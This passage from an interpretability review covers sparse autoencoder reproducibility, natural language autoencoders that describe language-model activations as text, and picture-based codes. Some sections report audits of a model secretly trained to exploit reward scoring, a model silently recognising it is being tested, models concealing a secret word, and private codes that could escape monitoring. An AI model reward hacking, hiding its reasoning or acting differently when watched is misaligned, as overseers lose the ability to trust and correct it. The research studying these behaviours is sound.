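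Some entries without a partner were still meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. A single SAE can therefore miss readable concepts that another run would find. The overlap between runs increased with longer training and decreased with longer codes. It was higher for SAEs with the penalty on activity than for TopK SAEs.

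Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between learned codes to the loss having many local minima. Sparsity rules out most rotations of a given code, but training can still settle on different codes that are each hard to improve by small steps.

To see which entries reappear across training runs, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2's activations. For each entry, they counted how many of the other SAEs contained a similar direction. On average, an entry reappeared in about 75% of them. This is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figure, but the two studies used different models, code lengths and matching rules. Most entries reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The table compares these two groups.

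| | Reappear in at least 95% of runs | Reappear in at most 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens that activate an average entry | 0.44% | 0.18% |
| Descriptions that mention a substring | 11.3% | 38.9% |
| Descriptions that mention a phrase | 32.0% | 4.1% |

Removing some of the recurring entries damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more than removing four times as many rare ones.

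The directions that did not reappear were not random, because each run's set of them filled much the same region of the activation space. For example, suppose the network represents an angle as a position on a circle. One SAE could cover the circle with directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another with directions at 60, 180 and 300. Every direction is then 60 degrees from its nearest match, a cosine of 0.5, so none counts as shared, yet both sets cover the same plane equally well. Within such a region, the code can again be remixed.

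Gerasimov and colleagues also built new SAEs from the directions that recurred most often across runs. After brief further training, these SAEs rebuilt the activations almost as well as ordinary ones. Like UDR's ranking of VAEs, this method relies on recurrence across runs, which does not guarantee that a direction is a concept.

### Usefulness on other tasks

Despite these problems, a sparse code could be useful if it helped researchers with other tasks, but the evidence that it does is mixed. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites a March 2025 update in which Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results on such tasks and gave SAE research a lower priority.

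How useful SAE codes appear for text classification depends largely on what they are compared with. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey from October 2026, contrasts two studies. Gallifant and colleagues reported good results for classifiers that used SAE codes, but the competing classifiers used only the activation at the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues also let the competing classifiers combine the activations of many tokens, and the apparent advantage of the SAE codes shrank. The survey cautions that the two studies differ in other ways too. Even so, a classifier on the original activations is a strong alternative for a user who already has labels.

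### A code made of sentences

An SAE learns a code whose parts still need names. In May 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a method in which the code itself is ordinary text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) applied it to several versions of Anthropic's language model, Claude. Chalnev independently developed a closely related method at about the same time.

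A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, both adapted from the model under study:

- **The verbaliser** is the encoder. It is a full copy of the model that receives a fixed instruction with the activation in place of one token, and writes four or five short passages about it.
- **The reconstructor** is the decoder. It is a copy of the model's layers up to the one under study. It reads only the text, and a linear function with an added constant turns its final activation into the rebuilt vector.

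Training begins with a warm start because the verbaliser and reconstructor work poorly without preparation. The verbaliser has never received an activation in place of a word, so at first it writes nonsense. In the warm start, Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and describes what a language model would probably be attending to at the end of each. The verbaliser learns to produce these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the descriptions.

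The main training then minimises the average of

‖h − R(t)‖²

where t is a text written by the verbaliser for the activation h, and R is the reconstructor. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser cannot, because choosing one word or another is a jump and gives no smooth slope to follow. It learns by reinforcement learning instead. It writes several texts for the same activation, and training makes the ones with lower reconstruction error more likely. A further penalty limits how far its choice of words can move from the style of the warm start.

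Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure reconstruction quality as the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the reconstruction error divided by the error of always guessing the average activation. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA gives 0.15, the fraction is 0.7. The warm start reached about 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised this to 0.6 to 0.8, leaving a fifth to two fifths of the variance unexplained. The method also takes a lot of compute. For a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters, reinforcement learning took 1.5 days on 16 high-end graphics processors.

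### Why the text need not be readable or true

The loss compares two vectors and contains no term for what the text means. Suppose the verbaliser swapped the words "dog" and "cake" in everything it wrote, and the reconstructor swapped them back before reading. Every rebuilt activation would be the same, and so would the loss. This is the remixing argument applied to words instead of numbers, and it holds for any reversible private code, including one that looks like gibberish.

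In early experiments without the warm start, some runs degenerated into garbled text while the variance explained kept rising. Readability comes from the warm start and the penalty for moving away from it.

The verbaliser can also score well by copying the input text. An activation depends on the text that came before it, so quoting that text helps the reconstructor recompute the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues limit the descriptions to under 500 tokens and use longer inputs, so the verbaliser can't copy everything, but it still sometimes quotes whole sentences.

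To check for a private code, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French. These changes reduced the variance explained only slightly, and the reduction didn't grow with training. So the reconstructor relied mostly on the ordinary meaning of the text. The test doesn't show that the descriptions are true, because a false statement also keeps its meaning when translated.

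### What the descriptions get right and wrong

On five tests with known answers, such as identifying a user's occupation from context, the descriptions became more informative during training. Some gains were small, such as a rise from 83% to 86% for Claude Opus 4.6 on a classification test. A language model that read the original text would probably have done well on all five, so the tests don't show that the descriptions have any advantage over reading the input.

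A harder test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had secretly trained to exploit flaws in the scoring of its answers. An AI agent had to find the root cause of the model's odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes. Agents with an NLA could succeed without seeing any of the training data. SAEs did not reliably help in any version of the test. They had entries for single habits but none for the idea that connected them. However, an NLA for a later layer also mentioned particular habits but not their common cause.

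Many details in the descriptions are false. The NLA's description of a passage on Korean historical records named a specific chronicle that the passage did not mention. In the tests with Opus 4.6, about 64% of claims about a text's theme were right, but only 28% of claims about named people or things and 24% of claims about finer details were. The error rate stayed roughly flat during training, while the quality of the writing declined.

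Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise looking for themes and trusting a claim more if it recurs at several neighbouring tokens. When they deleted claims one at a time, removing true claims damaged the reconstruction more than removing false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true.

### Editing a description

The reconstructor makes it possible to test a description by changing it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and read the activation at the end of the line. The description repeatedly mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had already planned a rhyme. They then

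1. changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the description,
2. ran the reconstructor on both versions and subtracted one result from the other, and
3. added a scaled version of this difference to the activation and let the model write the second line.

When the intervention was strong enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The experiment worked about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat". When the researchers replaced the whole activation with one rebuilt from the edited text, Opus 4.6 did not change its rhyme at all.

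The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the added vector might just have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this objection because its edit named no number. The model was asked for an odd number, but its instructions also mentioned a reward for even ones, and it usually gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description produced a vector that made odd answers much more common, so the description must have captured something that affects the choice. However, the original tendency to give even numbers depended on small details of the set-up and did not appear when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the public version of the model.

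### Starting from false descriptions

If readable text comes from the warm start, its content might come from there too. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test on Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small language model. The test changed only the target descriptions in the warm start. In the most revealing version, Claude wrote deliberately false descriptions.

After this warm start, the NLA explained 33% of the variance, compared with 61% for one that began with ordinary descriptions. Reinforcement learning raised these figures to 68% and 70%, nearly closing the gap. But more than 99% of the first NLA's claims were still false, so training had improved how well it rebuilt the activations from false statements without correcting the statements.

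One likely reason is that even the false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the input correctly, and the reconstructor relies heavily on that word. False statements can also carry information if they vary consistently with the input, as in the "dog" and "cake" example.

The ordinary NLA was a weak baseline, since its share of true claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning. Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 was much more accurate, so the result may differ in larger models. Reinforcement learning did remove useless text. When the starting descriptions all ended with the same sentence about destroying Carthage, that sentence soon disappeared because it took up space without helping the reconstructor. This pressure would not remove false claims that help the reconstructor.

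### Identifying a vector without explaining it

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) gives a general reason for such results. To rebuild an activation, a text only has to distinguish it from other activations, not explain what it does. In the paper's example, a description lists apologetic words that activate the state, such as "sorry", and then claims that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The reconstructor may need only the list, in which case deleting the claim or replacing it with a false one would hardly change the score.

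*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that Chalnev's descriptions were enough to find the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Picking one of 1,000 takes only about 10 bits, which a few well-chosen words can supply. Chalnev concluded that this mostly confirms "that the cycle is working, not that the descriptions are good". Linear probes classified the same activations better than the descriptions did.

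Šekrst and Geld also reinterpret the test in which Anthropic's researchers deleted claims. False claims close to the topic had helped the reconstruction more than unrelated false ones. One would expect this if the score rewards closeness to the right vector and truth helps only because true claims tend to be close. All the deleted claims were about the input text, so the test didn't cover claims about what the model was doing.

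Those claims matter most for safety checks. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to detect whether Opus 4.6 recognised that it was being tested without saying so in its answer. Signs of this recognition appeared in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned it. Making the prompts more realistic tended to reduce the signs. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state that only tracked how artificial a prompt looked would change in the same way.

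Their argument about the reconstruction score is convincing, but the descriptions still have some value. The editing experiments tested some of them independently, by using them to predict how the model would behave. Šekrst and Geld accept that these experiments show a causal link, and question only whether the state involved is a belief. But most descriptions are never tested this way, and for a hidden goal or an unspoken suspicion there may be no known answer to check them against.

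*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges each claim separately and distinguishes between the original reconstructor's score and an independent reconstructor's score. The independent reconstructor could not have developed a private code with the verbaliser, so its score is a stricter test of whether the text's ordinary meaning carries the information.

### Tests closer to practical use

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, propose to measure how much NLAs help someone who is examining a model. They tested three things on Qwen3-8B:

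- **Knowledge that the model does not report.** The NLA read activations from blog posts, old books and English essays. Another copy of Qwen then guessed the writer's age group, the period or the writer's native language, either from the descriptions or from the original text.
- **The effect of a misleading hint.** The model had answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, and a judge had to decide from the description whether a false hint had caused the error.
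- **Invented information.** The model had made up a fact because a tool was broken, and the judge looked for signs in the description that it represented the fact as invented.

With almost every wording of the question, Qwen guessed age, period and language more accurately from the descriptions than from the text. The descriptions are better evidence than a summary of the input because they brought out information that the model had but did not use in its answers. Claude Opus 4.8 guessed far better from the text alone, so the descriptions' advantage may disappear in stronger models.

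All the main scores improved during the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning. After that, some continued to rise, but the scores for a book's period and for the methods behind mathematical answers fell, even though reconstruction was still improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbaliser drops information that matters to a reader when other information improves the reconstruction more.

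In one side experiment, they gave the verbaliser the activations of 12 consecutive tokens, and its descriptions then copied an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the input, up from 2.8. A reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of the input, with no description, explained 64% of the variance, compared with about 80% for the full NLA. Much of a high score can therefore come from the input's own words.

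Bazzani and Mossing also changed the method by giving the verbaliser activations from 28 layers and a summary of earlier tokens, and by rewarding true claims and penalising false ones in a short final phase. The combination improved most scores and made the descriptions more accurate. Rewarding truth throughout training had worked less well. Vague claims are less likely to be false, so without a reward for detail, the descriptions became vague. For example, "indie music blog in Washington DC" became "music listing involving release or artist context".

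Neither these changes nor longer training helped detect the effect of a hint. Bazzani and Mossing cite a related study by Karvonen and colleagues, in which NLAs and other tools that read activations were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. The activations may not contain this information.

NLAs may be more useful for comparing models. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, studied models trained to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activations from those of the retrained model and had an NLA describe the difference. The descriptions were easy to check against the secret word, and they revealed it for most of the models. Training the NLA further on such differences improved its results on models left out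 of its training.

### A code made of pictures

*Pixel Auto-Encoder* (Furuichi and Phan, 2026) uses a small picture instead of text as the readable code for each activation. The language model is LFM3-1.7B, whose activations have 2,048 numbers. An encoder converts the activation at one layer into an image of 32 by 32 pixels in 32 colours, which can hold 5,120 bits. A decoder then rebuilds the activation from the image so that the model can continue.

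The encoder produces images that look like noise when it is trained only to rebuild activations. Furuichi and Phan therefore added a loss that makes each image look more like one of 1,613 symbols, such as a drawing of a ram. For each token, they chose the symbol whose concept had the most similar activation, and they gave this loss more weight when the match was clear. The concepts come from this fixed list, so the method does not discover new ones.

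The readable symbols made the language model worse. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options for the next word, was 19.5 originally, 20.8 with noise-like images and 26.2 with the symbols. Reconstruction error was highest where the images were clearest. Retraining the later layers lowered the perplexity with symbols to 24.5.

To test whether the concept a picture stands for affects the model's output, Furuichi and Phan replaced one picture with the picture for another concept. After "My favorite animal is the", the model's first choice changed from "elephant" to "bird" when they inserted the bird picture, and to "milk" when they inserted the milk picture. In 72 such trials, the word for the inserted concept was among the model's top ten choices 37 times and was its first choice 14 times.

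They also changed a few pixels at random in the pictures that most resembled their symbols.

| Pixels changed | Similarity to the symbol | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.898 | 41.2 |
| 1% | 0.880 | 84.1 |
| 5% | 0.813 | 727 |

Changing about ten of the 1,024 pixels barely changed how the drawing looked but doubled the perplexity. The decoder was relying on small deviations from the symbol that a person would take for noise. This is a visual form of leakage, because the picture shows a ram but much of the information the network uses is in details unrelated to rams.
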